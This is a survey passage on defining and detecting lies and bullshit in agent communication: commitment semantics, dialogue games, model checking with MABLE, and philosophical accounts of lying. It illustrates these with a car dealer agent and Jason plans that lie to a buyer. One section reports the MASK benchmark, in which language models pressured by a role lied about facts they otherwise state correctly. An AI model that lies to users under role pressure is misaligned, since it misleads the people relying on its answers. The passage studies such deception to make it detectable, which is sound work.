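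These programs can run on existing solvers, but somebody has to decide which falsehoods go into $D$. *Learning Dishonesty* (Sakama, 2013) considers how an agent might instead learn its rules for dishonest acts, modelled on how children learn to lie and then refine their methods.

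## Assertion as a public commitment, and the problem of checking private beliefs

The definitions so far compare the dealer's answer with what the dealer believes, but the buyer of the Renault never sees the dealer's belief base. It can compare the answer with the car itself or with what the dealer told somebody else. If another company built the dealer, that company keeps the dealer's beliefs on its own machines and has little reason to publish them. Some researchers have therefore defined assertion by what others can hold the speaker to afterwards, without requiring the speaker to believe anything.

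### Who can check what an agent believes

In 1998, Singh complained that the FIPA approach keeps agents from bargaining because it requires them to be sincere. He also argued that a standard is useless unless people can test whether an agent complies with it. When a transaction fails, the parties need to find out which agent broke the rules. FIPA lets an agent inform another of something only if it believes it is true, so a test would have to establish what the agent believes.

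Singh imagined an agent called Avi that sends the message that it is raining. An inspector could check whether Avi believes this by looking for the entry `raining` in a data structure called `beliefs`, but most working programs have no such structure. Even if two agents had identical entries, the rest of their code could make them act so differently that it would be unclear whether they believed the same thing. If the inspector doesn't require an explicit entry, anyone can claim anything about Avi's beliefs. Compliance then rests on the designer's word, and a programmer could establish it by adding a comment that the program is correct. Singh's 2018 lecture slides still called compliance "impossible under mentalism", meaning under any approach that defines messages by mental states.

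The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge first defined the formal version of this objection in 1998. He restated it in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) as the problem of determining whether an agent's program $\pi_i$ respects the semantics $[\![\ldots]\!]_C$ of a language $L_C$ whenever it communicates in $L_C$. Each precondition in the semantics then works as a specification. For FIPA's inform, this means proving that $B_i(\psi)$ holds whenever $\pi_i$ executes $\mathit{inform}(j,\psi)$.

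Computer scientists have long been able to prove properties of ordinary variables, such as that a counter never exceeds 10, because the program fixes each variable's value at every step. Nobody had an equivalent account of when an arbitrary program believes or intends something in the sense of FIPA's logic, so they had no basis for proving similar properties of beliefs and intentions. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) reports that FIPA conceded that demonstrating the correctness of an implementation was "not a problem which has been solved".

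In Wooldridge's problem, the verifier has the program. The buyer doesn't, so the buyer would still have difficulty checking beliefs even if someone worked out what belief means for every program.

### What a speaker answers for

At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the person raising it had in mind. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, treats messages the same way and defines each type by the commitments it creates. A commitment has a debtor, who makes it, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, and a context, which is the group within which the two deal with each other. Let $\mathit{Com}(d,b,\psi)$ mean that the dealer is committed to the buyer that ψ. Singh follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that every communication carries an implicit claim to be true, sincere and justified. An inform from the dealer to the buyer accordingly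 creates three commitments:

| Claim | Commitment | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| it is true | $\mathit{Com}(d,b,\psi)$ | check the car |
| the dealer believes it | $\mathit{Com}(d,b,B_d(\psi))$ | work out the dealer's beliefs from its other messages and actions |
| the dealer has reason to know it | $\mathit{Com}(d,G,\mathit{inform}(d,b,\psi) \leadsto \psi)$ | appeal to an authority within the group $G$ |

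The arrow is stronger than an ordinary "if". It means roughly that ψ is true whenever the dealer sends this message in a situation like the present one.

Singh's semantics therefore keeps sincerity, but as a commitment from the dealer to the buyer. A dealer who lies still makes a genuine assertion, but breaks that commitment. However, Singh thinks the commitment is of little use between strangers. Contradictory statements may expose an insincere agent, but nobody can reliably elicit an agent's beliefs without making large assumptions about its design. Open systems therefore have to rely on the commitments to truth and justification.

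A group can also adopt a public rule that partly substitutes for sincerity. One of Singh's examples from 1998 is a rule requiring a seller to quote the same price to every buyer within a set period. Two buyers can check this by comparing their quotes, without knowing what the seller thinks the goods are worth.

### One assertion from question to verdict

In *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti (2002) show how a program could track such commitments. Each commitment is a data object that records its debtor, creditor, content, condition and current state. Fornara and Colombetti keep only one of Singh's three commitments, the commitment to the truth of the content. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether car c7 is accident-free, and let ψ be the proposition that it is.

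1. The buyer asks. One agent cannot commit another, so the question only creates a *precommitment*, a proposal that the dealer should tell the buyer whether ψ. It lapses if the dealer doesn't react before a deadline.
2. The dealer could reject the question, which would cancel the precommitment. Instead it informs the buyer that ψ. This is what the buyer requested, so the precommitment becomes *fulfilled*.
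3. The inform also creates a new commitment, with the dealer as debtor, the buyer as creditor and ψ as content. It starts out as *conditional*, but the dealer attached no condition, so the system fills in one that is trivially true.
4. Because the condition is true, an update rule immediately makes the commitment *active*. It stays active as long as the truth of ψ is undefined.
5. A component called a notifier eventually sets ψ to true or false, and this setting is final. If ψ is true, the commitment becomes *fulfilled*. If ψ is false, it becomes *violated*.

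Only the buyer, as the creditor, can cancel the commitment. None of the steps depends on what the dealer believes about the car.

The commitment approach depends heavily on whether the notifier can check what was asserted. If the buyer asserts that it will pay by Friday, a bank can act as notifier. If the assertion is about a crash three years ago, somebody has to find evidence, and until then a false assertion stays active and looks the same as a true one. The approach replaces the question of what the dealer believes with the question of what happened to the car, which is usually easier for an outsider to answer. This advantage disappears when agents talk about themselves. If the buyer says that 8,000 is the most it would pay, or the dealer says that it doesn't know the car's history, the notifier would have to inspect the speaker's mental state to decide whether the commitment is violated.

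Inform and promise have the same definition in this system. "I will deliver the car on Friday" creates the same object whether the dealer is making a prediction or a promise. Fornara and Colombetti acknowledge that speech-act theory distinguishes the two and that the difference may affect how a group should handle violations. A dealer that wrongly predicted rain probably shouldn't receive the same penalty as one that failed to deliver.

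*Agent Communication and Institutional Reality* (Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti, 2004) later recast the theory, treating a communication language as a set of conventions for acting on institutional facts. On this view, the dealer's liability for what it said exists because the members of an institution recognise it, as they do ownership or a valid bid.

### Commitment stores and the right to assert

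In a dialogue game, two players make moves such as asserting, questioning and challenging, and each has a *commitment store*, a public list of the statements it has made and is prepared to defend. Asserting ψ adds ψ to the speaker's store. If the other player challenges ψ, the speaker has to give its reasons. The speaker is therefore committed to arguing for ψ, whereas for Fornara and Colombetti the commitment is eventually fulfilled or violated depending on whether ψ is true.

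Sklar, Parsons and Davies, in *When is it okay to lie?*, build on a game by Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud (2003), which also regulates when an agent may assert something. An agent can draw its arguments from its own beliefs and from what the other player has put on the public list. How good an argument it needs depends on its attitude:

| Attitude | May assert ψ if it has |
|---|---|
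| confident | any argument for ψ |
| careful | an argument for ψ and no stronger argument for ¬ψ |
| thoughtful | an argument for ψ that it has no reason to doubt |

Suppose the dealer's only argument that a car is clean is that the previous owner said so. If an insurer's report gives the dealer a stronger argument that the car has crashed, a confident dealer is still allowed to call the car clean, but a careful one is not. Now suppose that, instead of the report, the dealer learns that the previous owner bought the car second-hand and can't vouch for its early years. This casts doubt on the argument without suggesting a crash. A careful dealer is still allowed to call the car clean, but a thoughtful one must first find an answer to the doubt.

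The confident attitude can permit lying. If an agent believes whatever its best arguments support, a confident dealer with the insurer's report believes that the car has crashed. The attitude still allows the dealer to assert that the car is clean, which is a lie by the Jason definition.

Other players can't check any of these rules directly, because the speaker's beliefs are private. They can challenge the assertion and examine the reasons the speaker gives, but they can't see whether the speaker believes those reasons. Sklar and colleagues use this limit in their set $J$ of invented claims, described earlier, which they intended to permit lies while keeping every assertion open to challenge.

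They distinguish two ways of lying. In a direct lie, the agent asserts something although it has a stronger argument for the opposite. In an indirect lie, the agent's argument rests on a premise that it has better reason to reject. For example, the dealer might say that the car is clean because the insurer never paid out on it. The dealer believes that the insurer did pay out, but the payout could have been for a stolen radio, so the dealer has no strong argument that the car crashed. In BIC, the conclusion would be bullshit and the stated reason would be a lie.

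A challenge makes a lie harder to maintain. If $J$ contains only the lie itself, which Sklar and colleagues call a barefaced lie, the dealer has no further reason to offer. If the dealer invents reasons, each goes on the public list, where the buyer can challenge it too, and any of them may contradict something true that the dealer needs to say later. The dealer can end this by retracting the lie, which removes it from $J$. Sklar and colleagues give the example of a teacher who deliberately asserts a wrong answer, planning to retract it. The student objects, the teacher challenges the student to explain, and the teacher retracts the answer once the student has done so.

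But challenges won't reliably expose liars. Sklar and colleagues argue that constructing a justification for a lie is generally no harder than finding an acceptable argument for a truth, and may be easier in the short term. The buyer will catch a dealer that invents poor reasons, but it will also catch an honest dealer that has forgotten its good ones.

### Expressing a belief in public

Benoit Gaudou, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin take a position between these camps in *Grounding and the Expression of Belief* (2006). They keep belief in the account of assertion, but the belief that matters is the one the speaker has expressed. Their logic has an operator for what is *grounded* in a group, meaning roughly that it has become publicly established among the members. When the dealer asserts ψ to the buyer, the result is

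$$G_{\{d,b\}}(B_d(\psi)).$$

It is now public between the dealer and the buyer that the dealer believes ψ. This does not imply $B_d(\psi)$, that the dealer actually believes it. The buyer may privately think the dealer is lying, but it can't deny that the dealer has presented itself as believing that the car is clean.

Searle and Vanderveken had already held that an insincere assertion expresses a belief the speaker lacks, and the operator $G$ represents this expressed belief in the logic. $G$ also accounts for Moore's paradox. A dealer that says "the car is clean, but I don't believe it" is trying to establish publicly both that it believes the car is clean and that it doesn't, which is impossible because what is grounded must be consistent.

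An honest mistake shows the difference between expressing a belief in ψ and committing to ψ. If the car turns out to have crashed, the dealer has violated a commitment to ψ but may really have held the belief it expressed. The earlier definitions also carry over easily. A lie is a mismatch between the public and private attitudes, $G_{\{d,b\}}(B_d(\psi)) \land B_d(\neg\psi)$, and bullshit is a public belief with no private view behind it. Applying these definitions still requires knowing what, if anything, the dealer privately believes about ψ.

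### What a public record can prove

Suppose an observer can see every message the dealer sent and the final state of every commitment, but not the dealer's beliefs. If a car the dealer called clean turns out to have crashed, the dealer has violated its commitment, whether it was lying, bullshitting or relying on a faulty record. If the car turns out to be clean, the dealer has fulfilled its commitment in all three cases, even if it believed it was lying. Because the commitment's state depends only on the car, the observer cannot use it to tell whether the assertion was a lie or bullshit, which depends on the dealer's beliefs.

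Contradictions are more informative. Suppose the dealer tells the buyer that c7 is clean and, at about the same time, tells an insurer that it has crashed. If the dealer does not hold contradictory beliefs and hasn't changed its mind between the messages, there are three possibilities:

| What the dealer believes | "Clean", to the buyer | "Crashed", to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| the car is clean | sincere | lie |
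| the car has crashed | lie | sincere |
| neither | bullshit | bullshit |

The observer can conclude that at least one message was insincere, but can't tell which one or whether the dealer lied. Learning the truth about the car doesn't settle this, because the dealer may be wrong about it.

A long record of the dealer's assertions could help check Singh's third commitment, the claim to have reason to know. If the dealer has called a hundred cars clean and thirty of them had crashed, its word is unreliable and it lacks good reason to vouch for the next car. But an honest dealer with terrible records of its cars' histories would produce the same figures as a bullshitter.

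Broken promises raise the same problem. If the dealer doesn't deliver on Friday, the record shows a violated commitment, but not whether the dealer ever intended to deliver. True but misleading answers violate no commitment, so the record doesn't show the deception. A dealer that mentions last month's inspection to hide a crash has committed itself only to the claim that the inspection took place, which is true.

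A buyer that wants its money back can rely on the violated commitment and needn't prove what the dealer knew. Liability for the truth, unlike the ranking of dishonest acts by Sakama and colleagues, also gives an ignorant dealer a reason to look up a car's history before answering, because the dealer has to pay for every false "yes". But a buyer deciding whether to deal with the same agent again would want to know why the answer was false, because better records can prevent honest mistakes but not lies.

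### Reading beliefs out of the program

Singh's example of Avi is much less troubling for a BDI program, because the program has an explicit set of beliefs. If the auditor also has the program, the auditor can examine answers that the agent hasn't yet given.

Wooldridge had proposed a way of doing this even for programs without a belief base. He replaced belief with knowledge, as defined in the theory of distributed systems. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every state of the system where its position in the program and its own variables are the same as in the present state, since the agent cannot tell these states apart. His rule for inform is that the sender must know the content. In a small example, a program sets a variable `x` to 5 and contains a line that would inform another agent that `x` is not 5, but a jump always skips this line. The program then keeps adding 1 to `x` until it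 exceeds 6, and informs the other agent that `x` is greater than 6. This message obeys the rule because an agent knows the values of its own variables, and the false message is never sent. One can prove from the program text that the agent follows the rule.

Caminada defined lies and bullshit in terms of this kind of knowledge, so an auditor could apply his definitions to ordinary programs this way. The definitions would still misclassify honest mistakes.

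Wooldridge and colleagues came closer to BDI agents with MABLE, a C-like language in which each agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, and the beliefs can be false. A programmer adds claims about how the agents behave. The compiler passes the program and the claims to a model checker, which examines every possible execution and produces a counterexample if a claim fails. In their test, two agents each hold three beliefs, pick one at random and send it to the other. The checker confirmed the claim that whenever the first agent informs the second that `a` is 10, the first agent believes it. They then deleted the line that gave the first agent this belief and removed the requirement that senders believe what they send, and the claim was no longer valid.

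The same notation can separate lies from bullshit. For a dealer written in MABLE, a programmer could state two claims:

```
claim []((happens dealer send(inform buyer of (clean == 1));)
         -> (believe dealer (clean == 1)));      // always sincere

claim []((happens dealer send(inform buyer of (clean == 1));)
         -> !(believe dealer (clean == 0)));     // never lies
```

The symbol `[]` means "in every state". If both claims hold, the dealer never says that a car is clean without believing it. If only the second holds, the dealer never lies about this, but it bullshits in at least one possible execution.

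Model checking also works for dedicated BDI languages. Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* describes one such language, which runs on a set of Java classes intended for checking agent programs written in various languages.

Such a proof requires someone to hand over the dealer's code, and the buyer has to trust that the dealer it is talking to runs the version that passed. The checker also needs a closed system with a finite number of states. A MABLE program can't take input from outside while it runs, so the programmer has to model the environment as another agent, and the proof covers only the customers and crash reports that this model can produce.

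Learned beliefs add the problem of checking what an entry stands for. An entry called `clean` stands for an accident-free car because the programmer writes rules that use it that way. If a trained classifier adds the entry based on photographs, a model checker can still prove that the dealer's messages match its entries, but not that the classifier responds to crash damage rather than, say, fresh polish. A language model that answers the buyer directly has no labelled entries for an auditor to query.

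### Asking a language model what it believes

When a model has no belief base, researchers can ask it for its beliefs in a setting where it has no apparent reason to lie, and compare the answers with its statements elsewhere. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 1,500 test cases. In each case, one prompt pressures the model to make a false statement, usually by giving it a role and a goal. For example, the model has to speak for the organisers of the Fyre Festival, a luxury music event that collapsed in 2017, when someone asks whether customers were scammed. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact in separate, neutral prompts. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief elicited by the neutral prompts.

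The design separates lying from being wrong. A model that gives the same false answer in both settings is mistaken but honest by this measure, like the dealer with a faulty record. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. These figures are for models available in early 2025, tested with prompts written to encourage lying.

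Inferring a belief from the neutral answer is doubtful, because that answer is also a response to a prompt. Ren and colleagues ask in several ways and check that the answers agree, which guards against random variation. But the model could still say one thing in neutral settings and another in promotional ones without believing either. The pressure prompts add uncertainty, because a model that has been given a role may be answering in character.

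The benchmark finds a contradiction between assertions, like the one between the dealer's two messages about c7, and then assumes that the neutral assertion was sincere. This is sensible when a model has nothing obvious to gain, but it is still an assumption about the speaker. The Jason dealer's belief base contains `~safe(renault)` whether or not anyone asks about the car, whereas the benchmark infers a model's beliefs from the answers it gives when asked.

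## Whether a lie requires an intention to deceive

The accounts disagree about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive, so an auditor who knows what the dealer believed and what it said may still be unable to tell whether it lied. In BIC, a statement the speaker believes false is a lie only if the speaker intends the hearer to believe it. Panisson and colleagues mention an intention to deceive in their prose description of lying, but leave it out of their table of conditions for a lie in Jason. Caminada's definition also leaves it out. He thought the intention could be added but that the simpler definition was good enough. Heidenreich rejects that definition partly because it omits the intention.

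### Two things a liar can intend

According to James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), the traditional definition of lying is to state to another person something one believes is false, intending them to believe it is true. The lie doesn't have to succeed, so a girl who falsely says she has no homework is lying even if nobody believes her. Mahon also requires the speaker to take the hearer for a person, so nobody could lie to something they knew to be a robot. BIC drops this restriction because its agents can be programs.

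Mahon's example shows why the traditional definition may be too narrow. A crime boss has learned that one of his men is an undercover agent, but the agent doesn't suspect this. The boss tells him, "There are no informants in my organisation." He can't expect the agent, who is an informant, to believe this, but he wants the agent to think that the boss believes it. Mahon therefore offers a wider definition, in which the speaker intends the hearer to believe the statement, or to believe that the speaker believes it, or both.

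Sakama and colleagues call the boss's statement a lie about truthfulness, as opposed to a lie about truth, and define it as

$$\mathit{LIE}^B_{ab}(\psi) \;\equiv\; C_{ab}(\psi) \land B_a(\neg\psi) \land I_a(B_b(B_a(\psi))).$$

Only the last part differs from the definition of a lie about truth, which has $I_a(B_b(\psi))$ instead. Mahon's wider definition is the disjunction of the two.

The argument about the boss relies on the assumption that nobody can intend what they think is impossible. BIC has no axiom that rules out such intentions, so it allows the boss to intend the agent to believe the statement while being certain that the agent won't. Anyone applying the definitions therefore has to stipulate that the boss lacks this intention.

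There is also a way to convict the boss under the original BIC definition. Suppose, as speech-act theorists do, that anyone who communicates ψ also communicates that they believe ψ. Then:

1. The boss communicates that he believes there are no informants: $C_{ab}(B_a(\psi))$.
2. He believes that there is one, so he doesn't believe ψ, and he is aware of this: $B_a(\neg B_a(\psi))$.
3. He intends the agent to believe that he believes ψ: $I_a(B_b(B_a(\psi)))$.

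These are the three parts of a lie about truth, with $B_a(\psi)$ as the content, so the boss has lied in the original sense, but about what he believes rather than his organisation.

A speaker can also intend the hearer to believe a statement without intending the hearer to think that the speaker believes it. Sarah wants Andrew to believe, falsely, that one company is about to buy another. Andrew distrusts her, so she has a friend he trusts tell him that the takeover is coming and that Sarah doesn't believe it. Sarah then tells Andrew that the takeover is coming. She expects him to conclude that she is trying to lie to him but has her facts wrong, and that the takeover really is coming. Her statement is a lie by both of Mahon's definitions. It isn't one by the definition of Barry O'Neill, whose logic of communication includes only the intention that the hearer think the speaker believes the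 statement. Heidenreich faults O'Neill for this. The intention O'Neill chose seems to matter in the crime boss example, but Sarah's example suggests that it can't be the only one that matters.

Sakama and colleagues relax the requirement themselves when they define lying with an objective. For example, a woman falsely tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove. She may not mind whether he believes this, as long as he believes that she can't talk. Their formula for this case requires an intention about the objective but not about the statement.

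### Lies that everybody sees through

Several philosophers deny that a lie requires any intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an exam. The dean knows this, and the student knows that the dean knows, but the dean only punishes students who confess. The student therefore says, "I didn't cheat." He doesn't expect the dean to believe him or to think him sincere, so he isn't lying by either of Mahon's definitions. Many people would still call this a lie, and philosophers call it a bald-faced lie.

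If the intention goes, something else has to separate lies from jokes and lines in a play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four proposals:

| Philosopher | Besides saying something insincere, a liar must |
|---|---|
| Carson | guarantee, at least implicitly, that the statement is true |
| Roy Sorensen | make an assertion, which someone with no other evidence might believe |
| Don Fallis (2009) | think that the norm against saying what one believes false is in force |
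| Andreas Stokke | propose that the statement become common ground, which the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation |

Fallis later changed his definition because of Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*. Antony says that Brutus is an honourable man while the norm against saying what one believes to be false is in force, but he openly breaks it to convey the opposite. The revised definition requires a liar to intend to communicate something false.

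In Jason, the performative `tell` already presents its content as true, and the language has no performative for joking. The table of Panisson and colleagues therefore classifies messages in much the same way as Stokke's definition.

Carson and Sorensen disagree about bargaining. If a buyer understates the most it would pay, and both sides know that negotiators routinely do this, Carson thinks the buyer hasn't guaranteed that the statement is true and so hasn't lied. Sorensen would call it a bald-faced lie. Carson's own example raises a problem for his view, because the dean and the student also both know that the denial is false. If shared knowledge removes the guarantee in a negotiation, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also remove the guarantee from the student's denial.

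One of the two main replies from those who think lying requires an intention to deceive is to deny that the student asserts anything. Jessica Keiser argues this about Sorensen's examples, and a similar objection applies to Stokke. Two guests at a party can keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains something else. They accept a falsehood for the conversation, but this looks like pretence. If pretence is enough for common ground, then proposing something as common ground isn't enough to assert it. If common ground requires more, the student may not be proposing the statement as common ground.

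Others answer that the student does intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey counts an intention to conceal information as deceptive, even if the speaker doesn't want anyone to form a false belief. Jakub Rudnicki and a co-author argued in 2023 that bald-faced liars try to deceive an institution, such as a court or the secret police, rather than the people in the room who represent it. An agent system could have such an institution, for example a registry that records what dealers declare about their cars. But if the registry's rules require it to file whatever a dealer declares, filing a car as "clean" doesn't obviously give it the belief that the car is clean, so a dealer who falsely declares this exploits the rules without necessarily deceiving anyone.

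Krstić (2021) looks for a case that escapes these replies. A murderer called Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police arrive. Pinocchio wants to give him away but is afraid of him. The police know, but Tony doesn't, that Pinocchio's nose grows when he intends to lie. Pinocchio tells the police that Tony isn't in the house, expecting them to see his nose grow and conclude that Tony is inside. He wants the police to believe the truth, so he isn't trying to deceive them. Someone could still reply that he wants to deceive Tony, who would otherwise realise that Pinocchio is betraying him. That would save the link between lying and deceiving, but only if a liar can aim to deceive someone other than the person he is talking to, which both of Mahon's definitions rule out.

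### What ordinary speakers call a lie

Philosophers have also surveyed non-specialists. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, gave short stories to 216 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Each student read about an ordinary lie, a true statement, a bald-faced lie and a falsehood with a disclaimer such as "but I am really bad with dates and times", and rated each from 1 ("definitely did not lie") to 7 ("definitely lied"). More than 98 per cent rated the bald-faced lie at 5 or above, and nearly 94 per cent gave it a 7. Its average rating was 6.88, almost the same as the 6.89 for ordinary lies. Falsehoods with a disclaimer averaged 6.34, which is a problem for Carson, since a disclaimer withdraws the guarantee that the statement is true.

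An earlier study, by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay in 1981, found a larger role for the intention to deceive. On a similar scale, a statement that was false, believed false and meant to deceive scored 6.96. Without that intention, the score fell to 4.70, and without the belief that the statement was false, it fell to 3.48. The participants treated the intention as a typical feature of lies but gave more weight to the speaker's belief.

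Arico and Fallis didn't ask whether the bald-faced liars in their stories were trying to deceive anyone. They thought it very unlikely that 98 per cent of the students had assumed this, since everyone in the stories knew the facts or had solid evidence of them. But Meibauer (2016), in *Understanding Bald-Faced Lies*, asked participants about deceit in eight cases, and they generally judged the statements to be both lies and deceitful. The students may therefore have seen deceit in stories that Arico and Fallis thought contained none.

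*Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow* reports two experiments designed to avoid this problem. Participants read about speakers who gave themselves away by signs such as blushing, and most judged that these speakers had lied without intending to deceive. This is better evidence against the traditional definition, because participants made both judgements about the same statement. The results show how people use the word "lie", though, and a programmer may have good reasons to use it more narrowly. If the aim is to protect a buyer agent from false beliefs, for instance, lies that it can detect matter little.

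In a second experiment, 209 of Arico and Fallis's students read about a senator who says something false about his opponent on television. He appears on the evening news in some versions of the story and on a comedy show in others, and in some versions he is confused about which kind of show he is on.

| | He is on the news | He is on the comedy show |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks he is on the news | 6.55 | 6.43 |
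| He thinks he is on the comedy show | 5.19 | 4.50 |

The senator's belief about the programme affected the ratings more than the programme itself did. In an agent system with both serious and playful exchanges, an auditor who followed these judgements would check which kind the speaker thought it was in. However, even the joking senator scored above the midpoint of 4, which none of the definitions predicts. Arico and Fallis suggest that the students may assume all politicians are liars.

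### Knowledge, belief and actual falsity

In Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Mahon and BIC count Ibbieta's statement as a lie because he believed it was false, but Caminada's knowledge-based definition doesn't. Carson's published definitions also require a lie to be false, although he is willing to drop this condition.

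Athanassios Tzouvaras proposed three definitions of lying in terms of knowledge. Under one of them, a speaker lies by saying anything they don't know to be true. This is worse than requiring the speaker to know that the statement is false, because an honest dealer with a faulty record would be lying when it calls a crashed car clean. Arico and Fallis cite experiments in which adults and older children did not count honest mistakes as lies. Their own results can't show whether a lie must be false, because every lie in their stories was both false and believed to be false by the speaker.

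Defining lies by the speaker's beliefs lets an agent follow a rule against lying by consulting its own state. In BIC, an agent's beliefs about whether it is lying are always correct. If lies also had to be false, Ibbieta would wrongly believe that he had lied, and whether an agent broke the rule would depend partly on luck.

Philosophers also disagree about how firmly a liar must disbelieve the statement. Carson thinks the speaker need only believe that the statement is probably false, or not believe that it is true. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who do require a form of deception, also accept a lack of belief. On these views, the Jason dealer that calls the Renault fast without any belief about its speed can be lying, and much of what BIC calls bullshit becomes a kind of lie. A dealer that thinks a car has probably crashed falls between the categories. Plain Jason has no degrees of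 belief, so unless the programmer adds them, the dealer's belief base will contain either `~clean(c7)` or nothing about whether the car is clean. Its "yes" will count as a lie in the first case and as bullshit in the second.

### Lying about one's own mind

Panisson and colleagues count a false "I don't know" as a lie, and BIC does too if the speaker intends the hearer to believe it. Suppose the dealer believes that c7 has crashed but tells the buyer that it doesn't know whether the car is clean. Let χ be the claim that it has no view on the matter:

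$$\chi \;=\; \neg B_d(\psi) \land \neg B_d(\neg\psi).$$

Most of the disputes about lying don't affect this case. The dealer does have a view, so the claim is false, and it doesn't matter whether a lie must be false. In BIC, an agent has no view on ψ exactly when it believes that it has none, and all agents believe this about each other. Mahon's two intentions, that the buyer believe χ and that the buyer believe that the dealer believes χ, are therefore also equivalent here.

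If the buyer has just watched the dealer read the crash report, the dealer may say "I don't know" only to avoid having an admission on record. If the dealer doesn't intend the buyer to believe χ, the statement isn't a lie in BIC, but Stokke could still call it a bald-faced lie.

"I don't know" can also mean only that the speaker lacks good grounds for a belief. A dealer that believes a rumour that the car has crashed might honestly say it doesn't know, because it can't vouch for the rumour. An auditor has to decide whether the dealer is denying that it has the belief or only that it has good grounds for it. In Jason, the source annotation on `~clean(c7)` would help, because it records where the belief came from.

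### Applying the definitions to a program

To apply a definition that includes an intention, an auditor needs to find it in the program. A programmer can make it visible by writing it as the goal that triggers the message:

```
+!believes(buyer,clean(C)) : ~clean(C)
  <- .send(buyer,tell,clean(C)).     // a lie about truth

+!believes(buyer,believes(dealer,clean(C))) : ~clean(C)
  <- .send(buyer,tell,clean(C)).     // a lie about truthfulness
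```

The dealer has the same belief and sends the same message in both plans, so only the goals differ. The second goal requires the dealer to represent what the buyer thinks the dealer believes, which Panisson and colleagues' dealer doesn't do.

The table below applies six definitions to the crime boss, the student, Ibbieta, the dealer that bullshits about the Renault's speed, and the dealer that feigns ignorance and wants the buyer to believe it. The last column lists what a program would have to store, besides its messages, for an auditor to reach the verdict.

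| To lie is to say ψ while | Boss | Student | Ibbieta | Bullshit | "I don't know" | Needed besides the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believing ¬ψ (Jason table) | lie | lie | lie | no | lie | beliefs at the time of sending |
| believing ¬ψ and intending the hearer to believe ψ (BIC, Mahon's traditional definition) | no | no | lie | no | lie | beliefs, and goals about the hearer's beliefs |
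| believing ¬ψ and intending the hearer to believe ψ, or that the speaker does (Mahon's wider definition) | lie | no | lie | no | lie | the same, and goals about what the hearer thinks the speaker believes |
| believing ¬ψ and proposing ψ as common ground (Stokke) | lie | lie | lie | no | lie | beliefs, and which messages are serious |
| not believing ψ, which is false, and guaranteeing it (Carson) | lie | lie, but disputed | no | lie if the car is slow | lie | beliefs, the facts about ψ, and which messages carry a guarantee |
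| knowing ¬ψ (Caminada) | lie | lie | no | no | lie | what the speaker knows, which depends on the facts about ψ |

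## Whether bullshit is ignorance or indifference to truth

By most definitions, the dealer that calls the Renault fast without any belief about its speed isn't lying. Panisson et al. and Sakama et al. call such a statement bullshit. The idea goes back to Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005, first published as an essay in 1986), but Frankfurt defines a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. This differs from ignorance, since a speaker can be ignorant and still care about the truth, or know the truth and not care.

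### Speaking without trying to get it right

Frankfurt develops his account from an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told him she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. But as Wittgenstein saw it, she hadn't made an honest mistake either, because she wasn't trying to describe her feeling accurately. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit.

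Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which is fake because of how it was made, even if it is an exact copy of the real thing. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason, however weak, not to make it, but the bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. He says what suits his purpose and considers the facts only as far as he needs to to get away with it.

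Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be telling the truth, but a liar hides his wish that the hearer believe something false, while a bullshitter hides his lack of interest in whether what he says is true. Friends who try out opinions on religion or politics late at night may also say things they don't believe. Frankfurt doesn't count this as bullshit, because everyone involved understands that the speakers aren't committed to their statements.

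### What two failed queries can detect

Sakama and colleagues quote Frankfurt's remark that Pascal's statement is grounded neither in a belief that it is true nor in a belief that it is false. Their definition is stronger, because it requires the speaker to have neither belief. Suppose the dealer has a spotless record for car c7 and believes that the car is clean. If it would have called the car clean whatever the record showed, its answer isn't grounded in that belief.

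One of their examples doesn't quite fit their definition of bullshit. They write that a financial consultant who recommends shares "may or may not believe" that shares are the best choice. If he believes it, his advice is sincere under that definition.

The advantage of the stronger condition is that two failed queries on the dealer's belief base are enough to establish it. An auditor doesn't have to find out why the dealer gave the answer or what it would have said if it had known more.

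The table compares the two tests for a dealer that tells a buyer c7 is clean and wants the buyer to believe it.

| How the dealer arrives at "yes" | What it believes about c7 | Verdict in BIC | Verdict if bullshit is indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| says yes whatever its records show | clean | sincere | bullshit |
| says yes whatever its records show | crashed | lie | bullshit |
| says yes whatever its records show | nothing | bullshit | bullshit |
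| has no record, so guesses from the car's age and mileage | nothing | bullshit | not bullshit |

Sakama and colleagues report that Isaac and Bridewell have a category called pandering, in which the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true but may know whether it is.

The dealer in the last row should tell the buyer that it is guessing. But it is trying to be right, and its guess gives the buyer some information about the car if age and mileage are related to crashes. The indifferent dealer says yes to everything, so its "yes" gives the buyer no information. Better records would improve the guessing dealer's answers but would not change the indifferent dealer's.

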